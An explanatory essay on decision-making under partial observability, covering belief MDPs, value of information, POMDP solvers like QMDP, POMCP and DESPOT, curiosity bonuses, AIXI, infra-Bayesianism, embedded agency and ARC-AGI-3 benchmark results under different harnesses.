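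Beliefs can therefore serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, which researchers call the *belief MDP*. It has infinitely many states, since a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. The reward for an action is its average over the belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,o})\Big],$$

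where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this reward may seem strange, because the agent appears to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. It causes no trouble as long as the transition and observation models are correct, because the probabilities then match how often the agent really is in each state. The guarantee fails if the models are wrong or the true situation is missing from the list of states.

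A score for each state would be useless here. A robot that knew where the mug was would have a cost of 3 in either case, but a robot that is only 70 percent sure cannot get its average cost that low.

Replacing the belief with its most likely state doesn't work either. The kitchen is the most likely room whether its probability is 70 percent or 99 percent, but the camera is worth considering only at 70 percent. In one important exception, the agent can act on a single estimate as if it were the truth. Zhu describes the classical result that if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the best controller takes the rule it would use if it knew the state and applies it to the average of the belief. A drone holding its position in light wind comes close to meeting these conditions. The mug robot doesn't, because averaging the kitchen and office locations gives a point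 in the hall, where the mug certainly isn't.

### What a look is worth

If the robot goes to the room the camera indicates, it goes to the wrong room 10 percent of the time, so the expected cost of fetching the mug is $3 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 3.2$. Without the camera, the expected cost is 3.6. The difference of 0.4 is the *value of information*. Using the camera adds 0.35, for a total of 3.55, so the robot should use it, though it saves only 0.05.

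The value of information depends on the decision as well as the camera. Suppose the robot already believes "kitchen" with 95 percent probability. If the camera then indicates the office, that probability falls to 68 percent, but the robot should still go to the kitchen first. Looking is worth nothing here because no result could change the robot's choice, even if it shifted the belief considerably.

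Information never has negative value if obtaining it carries no penalty, because the agent can always ignore it. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) expresses this by comparing two planners. A *closed-loop* planner expects to use each new observation, and an *open-loop* planner commits to a sequence of actions in advance. The closed-loop value is always at least as high. But closed-loop planning takes more computation, because the plan needs a branch for every observation. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, there are $(|A||\Omega|)^d$ possible histories after $d$ steps, compared with $|A|^d$ for open-loop planning.

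A POMDP treats looking and acting the same way. Driving into the kitchen moves the robot and also reveals whether the mug is there. A planner that solves the belief MDP accounts for both effects, so it doesn't need a separate reward for curiosity.

### A shortcut that ignores the value of looking

Solving the belief MDP is hard, and one popular shortcut is to solve the ordinary MDP instead. *QMDP*, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, computes the optimal action values as if the state were visible and then averages them over the belief:

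$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a).$$

This treats the state as uncertain for the present action and known from the next step on. The problem with this appears if the robot can also pause, an action with a reward of −0.3 and no other effect.

| Action in the hall | QMDP score | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| go to kitchen | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| go to office | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| consult camera | 0.35 + 3 = 3.35 | 3.55 |
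| pause | 0.3 + 3 = 3.3 | 3.85 |

QMDP gives the pause the best score because it assumes the robot will know where the mug is as soon as the pause ends. Nothing has changed after the pause, so the robot pauses again and never fetches the mug.

Without the pause, QMDP would choose the camera, but for the wrong reason, since it would give the same score to a broken camera that names a room at random. QMDP can also skip useful information. Suppose the robot starts in an elevator one move from the hall and can use the camera only from the elevator. QMDP estimates a cost of $1 + 3 = 4$ for driving on and $0.35 + 4 = 4.35$ for using the camera first. The robot drives on because QMDP assumes the mug's location will be known by the time the robot reaches the hall. The true costs are 4.6 without the camera and 4.55 with it, so the robot loses 0.05, which is the value of the information minus the cost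 of getting it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) gives this same difference as a general lower bound on the loss for planners of this type, and describes cases where failing to take informative actions is catastrophic.

Sutton and Barto nevertheless note in their teaching slides that QMDP can work surprisingly well. It does so when ordinary actions happen to reveal the state soon enough. QMDP also gives a useful lower bound on cost, because knowing the state can only help. A search can therefore use it as an admissible heuristic, provided the search then works out what the agent would learn from each observation.

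### The shape of the exact value function

Write $b$ for the probability that the mug is in the kitchen. Each complete plan has a fixed cost for each place the mug could be, so its expected cost is a straight line in $b$:

- Kitchen first costs 3 or 5, so the line is $5 - 2b$.
- Office first costs 5 or 3, so the line is $3 + 2b$.
- Consulting the camera and following its advice costs 3.55 in either case, so the line is flat.

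The best the robot can do is the lowest of the three:

$$V^*(b) = \min\{\,5 - 2b,\;\; 3 + 2b,\;\; 3.55\,\}.$$

The graph looks like a tent with its top cut off. The robot should use the camera when $b$ is between 0.275 and 0.725, and otherwise drive straight to the more likely room. A second look is never worthwhile here, because any result from the first moves the belief outside that range.

In general, a plan for $t$ steps is a tree that gives a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining $t-1$ steps. Each tree's value is linear in the belief, so the optimal value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions when the agent maximizes reward, or the minimum when it minimizes cost. With rewards, the function is lowest toward the middle of the belief space, where the agent is too unsure of the state to choose actions that fit it.

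Exact solvers use this shape by storing the linear functions, but there can be a vast number of them. From $n$ trees for the remaining steps, one can build $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$ trees that are one step longer. With four actions and two observations, that gives 4 trees for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and over a billion for four. Most of these trees aren't the best plan for any belief, so a solver can discard them, but it must first identify them. Kaelbling and colleagues' exact algorithm avoids building the complete list and was faster than earlier methods, but it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

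Better programming can't remove this difficulty completely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems that come up in computing heuristics. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that without a limit on the horizon, finding an optimal policy is undecidable: no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. For ordinary MDPs, by contrast, a program can compute optimal policies in polynomial time, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes. When the state is hidden but the agent discounts future rewards, a solver can still get arbitrarily close to the best value by ignoring the distant future, but this may take an enormous amount of time.

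### Solvers that sample

These results concern the worst case. Practical solvers do well on many problems by considering only a small part of the belief space. *Point-based* solvers keep linear functions only for a sample of beliefs that the agent could reach. SARSOP, one of the fastest, computes a policy before the agent starts to act.

POMCP, which Silver and Veness (2010) present in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, plans while the agent acts. Both of its parts need only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

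The first part stores the belief as a set of sample states, or particles. With 1,000 particles, the mug robot would start with about 700 that have the mug in the kitchen and 300 that have it in the office. If the real camera reports that the mug is in the kitchen, the program simulates a camera answer for each particle and keeps the particles whose answer matches. On average that leaves 630 kitchen particles and 30 office particles, which again puts the probability of the kitchen at 95 percent. POMCP draws more samples until it has a full set. An observation that matches no particle would leave the set empty, so Silver and Veness add slightly altered particles along the way.

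The second part is a Monte Carlo tree search over histories of actions and observations. Each simulation draws a state from the particles, but the simulated agent chooses its actions from the history alone, so it can't rely on knowing the state as QMDP does. In this search, consulting the camera is worthwhile because the agent can choose a different room depending on the camera's answer.

DESPOT (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) draws a fixed number $K$ of scenarios in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and the random numbers that determine every later outcome. The search tree contains all actions but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. The game Laser Tag has 5 actions and about 1.5 million observations, so a full tree three steps deep has about $4 \times 10^{20}$ histories. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree of the same depth has at most 62,500.

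A plan can fit the sampled scenarios too closely, much as a planner can exploit errors in its model. DESPOT guards against this by penalizing plans for their size. In a version of Pac-Man where the player has limited senses, the penalty raised the average score from 270 to 318.

Ye and colleagues compared the solvers, giving POMCP and DESPOT one second per action. Higher scores are better, and a dash means the problem was too large for SARSOP.

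| Problem | States | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (catch a hidden target) | 870 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Laser Tag (same, with noisy laser readings) | 4,830 | – | −19.6 | −8.5 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.6 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | – | 12.2 | 18.6 |
| Pac-Man with limited senses | about $10^{56}$ | – | 294 | 318 |
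| Bridge Crossing | 10 | −7.4 | −20.0 | −7.4 |

In RockSample, a rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check rocks from a distance, but its checks are less reliable at longer range. The table probably understates POMCP's performance. Silver and Veness had reported POMCP scores of 20.7, 20.0 and 15.3 on the same three RockSample problems, and Ye and colleagues, who developed DESPOT, suggest that differences in settings and computers may explain the gap. DESPOT still leads on those figures, but by a smaller margin.

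The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a particular solver. In Bridge Crossing, a person stands near one end of a dark bridge with ten positions and can step forward, step back or call for rescue. There are fewer than 177,147 action sequences, and trying them all would show that the best plan is to keep walking. POMCP calls for rescue instead. Its simulations rely on a default policy that calls for rescue, and the penalty for rescue is smaller near the start, so every step forward looks like a mistake.

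Information that takes many steps to gather causes similar trouble, because the effort comes first and the search may never reach the benefit. According to *GammaZero* (2025), online planners without effective heuristics struggle to look far enough ahead in such tasks. The paper proposes training a network to guide the search. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) proposes a heuristic that accounts for the effort of long information-gathering sequences. This heuristic takes longer to compute than QMDP, but the extra time proved worthwhile in tasks that need a lot of information gathering.

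### Memory without explicit beliefs

Most agents need some memory, even if they don't compute probabilities. A mug robot that chooses by its latest observation alone can get stuck in a loop. The hall looks the same before and after it has searched the kitchen, so if the mug is in the office, a fixed rule such as "in the hall, go to the kitchen" sends it back to the kitchen forever. Choosing at random gets it out of the loop, and the best average cost it can achieve this way is 4.83, by picking the kitchen about 60 percent of the time. A single bit of memory, "I have searched the kitchen", lowers the average cost to 3.6.

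The best policy sometimes needs only a little memory. In the *tiger problem*, a standard example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. Reports of "left" and "right" cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard one than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a small diagram that tracks this count can represent the optimal policy. If listening is only 65 percent accurate, the diagram grows, because the agent has to hear one side five more times than the other before it opens a door, which makes it about 96 percent sure. No formula based on a problem's size limits how much memory its best policy needs, and for some problems no finite amount is enough.

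*Predictive state representations*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, describe the present situation by predictions about future observations instead of probabilities of hidden states. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. For the mug, the single test "if I drive to the kitchen, I will see the mug there" is enough, because every other prediction follows from its probability $p$. The robot will find the mug in the office with probability $1 - p$, and the camera will report the kitchen with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, which is 0.66 when $p = 0.7$.

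The update also uses only predictions. The chance that the camera reports the kitchen and the robot then finds the mug there is 0.63. Dividing this by 0.66, the chance that the camera reports the kitchen, gives the new $p$, the same 95 percent as before. In general, the agent divides the chance of the new observation followed by the test's observations by the chance of the new observation alone. A linear representation of this kind never needs more core tests than the POMDP has states, and it may need fewer. Because the agent can check every quantity in it, a program can estimate it without anyone naming the hidden states. Finding a good set of tests and gathering enough data on each one is difficult.

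Most current systems learn what to remember during training. A recurrent network updates its memory $m_t$ by computing $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, as PlaNet's world model does for the deterministic part of its state. The exact belief update has the same form, with the belief in place of the memory, so a large enough network could learn it. But the usual losses don't require the network to store probabilities.

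Gaspard Lambrechts, Adrien Bolland and Damien Ernst tested in 2022 whether networks learn something like the belief anyway. They trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in small problems where they could also compute or approximate the true belief. They then measured the mutual information between that belief and the network's memory, which is zero if the memory reveals nothing about the belief. Mutual information rose during training, and networks with higher values tended to earn higher returns. It fell for hidden variables that didn't affect the best action, so the networks had apparently learned to track the part of the belief that mattered for the task. This method shows that the memory contains the information, but not how the network uses it.

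Approximate beliefs are a compromise between the two approaches. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller consider learning on exact beliefs promising for small problems but too computationally demanding for larger ones, so they train on approximations instead (*Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*).

### Paying for information itself

A planner that solves the belief MDP looks for information only when it expects to use it. Some researchers instead add information to the score. The best-known proposal comes from *active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy. An agent of this kind chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest *expected free energy*. Under one common way of writing it,

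$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is low when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. The designer expresses these preferences as a probability distribution $\tilde p$. The second term is the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which observations will change the agent's belief $q$ about the state. Because of the minus sign, the agent favors plans from which it expects to learn more.

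Suppose that, for the mug robot, one unit of cost counts as one unit of free energy. Consulting the camera reduces the robot's uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.29 nats on average, an expected information gain of 0.32 nats. Including this gain in the score helps a robot with a short horizon, which would otherwise count only the camera's cost of 0.35 and not the later saving. An information term can also help when rewards are rare or the agent is still learning how the world works.

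But the agent also favors gathering information it can't use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a parcel has arrived in the mailroom, and another camera shows whether it has, also at a cost of 0.35. If the robot's states include the parcel, a perfectly accurate look gains $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. After the cost is subtracted, looking lowers $G$ by 0.34, so the robot will check the camera on its way to fetch the mug, even though the information has zero value for that errand. If the designer makes each unit of cost count ten times as much, the robot no longer looks, so its behavior depends on a scale the designer has to set.

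The origin of the formula is also disputed. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that expected free energy isn't simply ordinary free energy applied to the future. The extension they consider natural discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals that extension minus an information gain, so the drive to explore doesn't follow from minimizing free energy alone. This objection concerns the theory's claim to derive curiosity from a single principle, and the score could still be useful in practice.

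A recent experiment suggests that a poorly chosen information bonus can harm planning. Laouar and colleagues tested a version of POMCP that gives a bonus to actions with high *observation entropy*, meaning actions whose observations are hard to predict. This is a cruder measure than expected information gain, because a broken camera that names rooms at random has high observation entropy but provides no information. On three benchmarks with large observation spaces, with between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision, this planner performed worst of the comparison methods. On two of the three, even a planner that ignored all future observations did better. They suggest that the bonus may lead the planner to seek observations unrelated to the reward, though they acknowledge that a planner with the same bonus had done well elsewhere.

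Their own planner, VOIMCP, estimates the value of information directly. Its search considers two versions of every action, one that branches on the observation and one that ignores it. The branching version's estimated value is reduced by a fraction $\kappa$, so the search chooses it only when using the observation adds more than this penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this rule can reduce total reward by at most 1, out of a possible 10. Ignoring observations leaves more simulations for searching further ahead, and VOIMCP had the highest average reward on all three benchmarks.

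The planners in this experiment had accurate models of their problems, so the results concern only how they used their computing time. Laouar and colleagues also note that VOIMCP can fail when an observation is valuable but the search hasn't yet found a way to use it, because the planner may then keep choosing the version of the action that ignores the observation.

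## When the world is larger than the agent's model

With the doors closed, the mug robot could still plan well, because its designer had listed both rooms and had given it the camera's accuracy. An open-ended environment is one that keeps presenting states, objects or tasks that the agent's model did not provide for. The term runs together four shortfalls that need different remedies:

| What the agent lacks | The mug robot's version |
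|---|---|
| The probabilities in an otherwise correct model | It knows that a grasp can slip, but not how often |
| Any hypothesis that is true | It assumes one fixed slip rate, but wet mugs always slip and dry ones never do |
| The concept of some object or action | The mug is in a dishwasher, and its model has no such place |
| A position outside the world it models | Planning drains the battery that it needs for driving |

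More practice will teach the robot how often its gripper slips. It won't add a dishwasher to the robot's list of places.

### Unknown probabilities

Suppose the robot's usual grip works half the time, so a mug takes two grasps on average. A new grip either always works or never works, and the robot thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it always works. If the robot plans as though each attempt had a 0.4 chance of success, it expects the new grip to take 2.5 grasps per mug and never tries it. But a single attempt would show whether the new grip works, and after a failure the robot could go back to the usual one.

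| Mugs to fetch | Expected grasps, usual grip only | Expected grasps, trying the new grip first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.6 |

The experiment is a waste for one mug and pays off from two onward. *Bayes-adaptive* planning, a name that comes from Michael Duff's thesis *Optimal Learning* (2002), works this out by making the agent's uncertainty part of the state. The planner searches over pairs $(s, b)$, where $b$ is a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities $\theta$. The chance of the next state is the average over that distribution,

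$$\Pr(s' \mid s, b, a) = \int P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

and each result then updates $b$ by Bayes' rule. This is a POMDP whose hidden part, $\theta$, never changes. Its optimal policy experiments exactly as much as the later use of the answer justifies.

The number of pairs grows quickly because each distinct record of results gives a different $b$. Ten grasps with one grip can produce eleven different success counts, and ten grasps with each of ten grips can produce about 26 billion combinations of counts. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) handles this much as POMCP handles hidden states, by drawing one set of probabilities from the current belief at the start of each simulation and using it until the simulation ends.

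A cheaper method adds an *exploration bonus* to the reward, for example

$$R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred. It depends on novelty alone, so the robot would earn as much for trying out grips on the office lamp as for trying them on a mug.

Counting also fails with camera images, because no two are identical. Many designers therefore reward the agent for prediction errors, on the theory that surprising situations are ones it hasn't yet learned. A well-known problem is that random events keep producing errors even after the agent has learned all it can. If a screen shows heads or tails at random, even a perfect model gives each result a probability of 0.5, so its error stays at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats however long the agent watches. A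 robot rewarded for such errors may never leave the screen. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

A bonus for what the agent *learns* avoids the trap in this case. If the robot starts with no idea of the screen's odds, it gains 0.19 nats of information about them from the first result and only 0.005 from the hundred-and-first. This gain can rarely be calculated exactly for a neural network, so a common substitute is disagreement within an ensemble of models. That disagreement also shrinks with experience, because models trained on enough coin flips all come to predict 0.5.

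### When every hypothesis is false

Bayes-adaptive planning assumes that the agent's distribution over models includes the true one. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that every grasp works with probability 0.9 or that every grasp works with probability 0.5. In fact, dry mugs never slip and wet ones always do, and 40 of its first 100 grasps are on wet mugs. If the robot began with equal confidence in both hypotheses, the 60 successes and 40 failures favor 0.5 by more than a trillion to one, so it is now practically certain of a false hypothesis. It will keep grasping at a wet mug, expecting an even chance of success each time, and it has no reason to fetch a towel.

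One answer is to leave no hypothesis out. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) sets out AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. At time $t$, with a last step $m$, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

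The formula is easiest to read from the right:

1. Take an imagined future, and find every program $q$ that would output exactly the observations and rewards so far and then that future, given the agent's actions. $U$ is a universal computer that runs the programs.
2. Give each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
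3. Multiply the total weight by the rewards in that future.
4. Work backward from step $m$, summing over what the world might do and maximizing over what the agent might do.

AIXI includes model-building in the planning loop. The rule "a grasp slips if the mug is wet" can be written as a short program, so AIXI wouldn't keep assuming a fixed slip rate. For yes-or-no predictions, a theorem that goes back to Ray Solomonoff shows that the expected sum of squared errors over all time is at most $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2} K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most 347, so the errors must eventually become small.

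No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine what every program will output. Hutter also describes a version with limits on program length $l$ and running time $t$, but its computation time per step is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. With a length limit of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

The next objection holds even with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff's theorem covers only what happens along the path the agent takes. The weights also depend on the choice of $U$, because a program that is long on one universal computer may be short on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses both facts to prove that for any computable policy, some choice of $U$ makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold.

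The construction gives most of the weight to a world in which any deviation permanently ends all reward. Suppose the mug robot earns 0.1 per step for standing still and 1 for useful work, and believes with 95 percent probability that moving would end all reward. The expected reward for moving is then 0.05 per step, which is less than 0.1, so the robot stands still. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for a motionless robot, so it is still 95 percent sure after a million steps.

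Such a $U$ is contrived, and a natural choice might behave better, but "natural" has no accepted definition here. Leike and Hutter also show that the usual fallback, Pareto optimality, doesn't rule out any policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and in the class of all computable environments this is true of every policy. Forcing the agent to explore would break the deadlock, but the agent would then try everything, including the stairs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually destroy or disable itself if its world makes that possible.

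### Scoring by the worst case

A different response to missing hypotheses is to stop demanding complete ones. Theories of *imprecise probability* let an agent hold a set $\mathcal{C}$ of models without saying how likely each one is. A common rule then scores a policy by its guaranteed minimum:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_m^\pi\big[\text{return}\big].$$

Suppose the robot represents the chance $b$ that the mug is in the kitchen only as a range, from 0.4 to 0.8. Going to the kitchen first has an expected cost of $5 - 2b$, which is at worst 4.2. Going to the office first has an expected cost of $3 + 2b$, which is at worst 4.6. Consulting the camera has an expected cost of 3.55 for every $b$, so the robot consults it to minimize its worst-case expected cost.

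Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning based on this rule, in a series of essays since 2020. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "Dry mugs never slip, and anything may happen with wet ones" is a valid hypothesis. The aim is a guarantee that holds even if no model the agent could store is exactly right. When one of the agent's partial descriptions is true and it can safely learn which one, it should eventually earn about as much as that description guarantees.

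If the agent applied Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then looked for the new worst case, the worst distribution after an observation might differ from the worst one before it, and the agent could abandon a plan it had just judged best. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach to each distribution a running record of the reward expected in the branches that did not happen, so that the worst case still refers to the whole plan.

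Critics say minimum-guarantee scoring is too cautious, and the mug example shows why. If the robot has no camera and allows every $b$ from 0 to 1, going to either room first has a worst-case cost of 5. The robot would then pay a colleague 4.9 to fetch the mug, even though going to the kitchen first is worse than that only if $b$ is below 0.05. If the set also contains a model in which the floor gives way whatever the robot does, every plan gets the same very bad score and the rule cannot rank them. A narrower set, or a prior over several sets, reduces the caution, but the designer is then again claiming to know what cannot happen. The objection seems to me less about the rule than about who picks the set, and infra-Bayesianism still requires someone to pick it.

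### Objects and actions nobody listed

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected-utility theory its standard form, but Savage thought it ridiculous to use the theory to plan one's whole life in advance, against every possible state of the world. People instead reason within *small worlds*, whose states each group many possibilities together. For example, the state "mug in kitchen" covers a clean mug or a dirty one, on any shelf. Savage admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

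A badly chosen small world can break the belief update. Suppose the robot searches both rooms and doesn't find the mug, because it is in the hall dishwasher. The robot's model gives this result a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides by zero. The designer can add a state called "somewhere else" with a small initial probability, such as 5 percent. After the two failed searches, that state has a probability of 1, so the robot can detect that its model is incomplete, though it still can't plan a route to "somewhere else".

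Once the robot learns about the dishwasher, it needs new probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, derive a rule from assumptions about consistent choice. The new possibility gets some probability, which the rule doesn't determine, and the old ones keep their proportions. If the robot hears of the dishwasher before searching and gives it 20 percent, the kitchen falls from 70 to 56 percent and the office from 30 to 24, so their ratio stays seven to three. Ordinary Bayesian updating does the reverse, ruling out possibilities and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

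In this framework, a state specifies what every available action would lead to. Two actions (look in the kitchen, look in the office) with two possible results (mug, no mug) give $2^2 = 4$ states. If the agent discovers a third action with the same two possible results, each state splits in two, making $2^3 = 8$. If it instead discovers a third result, such as "broken mug", the original four states remain and five new ones are added, making $3^2 = 9$.

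Keeping the old proportions isn't always sensible. If the robot learns that people load the dishwasher only with mugs from the kitchen, the kitchen should lose a larger share of its probability than the office. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) make this kind of objection in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, arguing that becoming aware of something can itself be evidence about what one already knew. Neither side explains how an agent comes up with the dishwasher as a possibility, which is most of the problem for a robot.

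### An agent inside its own world

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations from it, but its computation takes place outside the environment. None of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's memory can't have a separate setting for every state of the world. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ settings, but a world that contains this memory and just one more bit has $2^{n+1}$ states.

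The mug robot faces a more practical version of this problem. Suppose its battery holds 4 units of energy, each move or grasp uses 1, and each further step of lookahead uses 0.5. Finding the three-action plan by search uses 1.5 units, which leaves 2.5 for a plan that needs 3. The robot's model predicts success because it leaves out the energy used for planning. If the robot had followed a fixed rule, "go to the kitchen first", instead of searching, it would have fetched the mug. To predict its battery level exactly, the robot would have to simulate its own planner, including the planner's simulation of itself, and so on without end, so it has to use a rough estimate.

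Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four connected problems:

- *Decision theory*: how to evaluate an action the agent won't take, when the agent may be able to work out from its own program that it won't take it.
- *Embedded world models*: how to reason with a model smaller than the world, including about conclusions the agent hasn't had time to calculate.
- *Robust delegation*: how an agent can trust a successor that knows more, including its own later self.
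- *Subsystem alignment*: how to keep parts of the agent from pursuing aims of their own.

Their essay describes these problems but doesn't solve them. It implies that a long plan is provisional in a way ordinary replanning doesn't account for, because the robot that replans next month may have a different model. Today's plan has to allow for what that robot will do.

Javed and Sutton (2024) hypothesize that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it couldn't represent the best policy or value function even with unlimited data. They call this the *big world hypothesis* and expect it to remain true as computers improve, partly because better computers and the agents that run on them also make the world more complex.

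An agent too small to model its whole world may do better by continuing to learn, even if the world never changes. Suppose mugs slip 10 percent of the time on one floor and 50 percent on another, and the robot can store only one slip rate. The best fixed value is 30 percent, which is off by 20 points on both floors. If the robot instead spends a week on each floor and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, the estimate averages about 45 percent after 20 grasps on the second floor. This advantage disappears if the robot changes floors after every grasp. But *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks as they keep learning, until they do no better than shallow networks.

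The hypothesis is an unproven claim about typical problems. The size of the world alone doesn't establish how much an agent gains from continuing to learn. For example, chess positions far outnumber the parameters of any network, yet a network that has stopped learning can play at grandmaster level.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can build a model of an unfamiliar world from scratch. It consists of small computer games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. In each game, it can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and cell selection. The agent is not told what the actions do, which object it controls or how to win (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026).

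The foundation set up its own game studio to make the games, which contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They rely on basic notions such as objects, geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were really different, the developers tested whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they relaxed this somewhat for the opening level, which is a tutorial. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. There are 25 public games, which *Schema* (2026) counts as 183 levels, plus 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for a competition.

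Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games refers to this threshold and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

The score rewards learning in few actions. If a representative human needed $h$ actions for a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent earns $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count more, so the levels of a five-level game have weights of 1 through 5. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $6/15$, or 40 percent.

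| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | release prompt | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show the same model tested on the same semi-private games with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations instead of losing them.

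The difference comes largely from memory. Under the Standard harness, a rule the model works out but doesn't write down is lost at the next move. More reasoning per move helps it recover, and raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. With the Provider Adapter, the same change made almost no difference (98.4 and 98.6 percent). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none.

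For comparing models, 62.7 percent is the better figure because the Standard harness doesn't depend on one company's features. It is also more comparable to the 0.50 percent at release, when each model's whole reply carried over to the next turn. The Provider Adapter figure is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember their own reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the developer reports them along with the cost.

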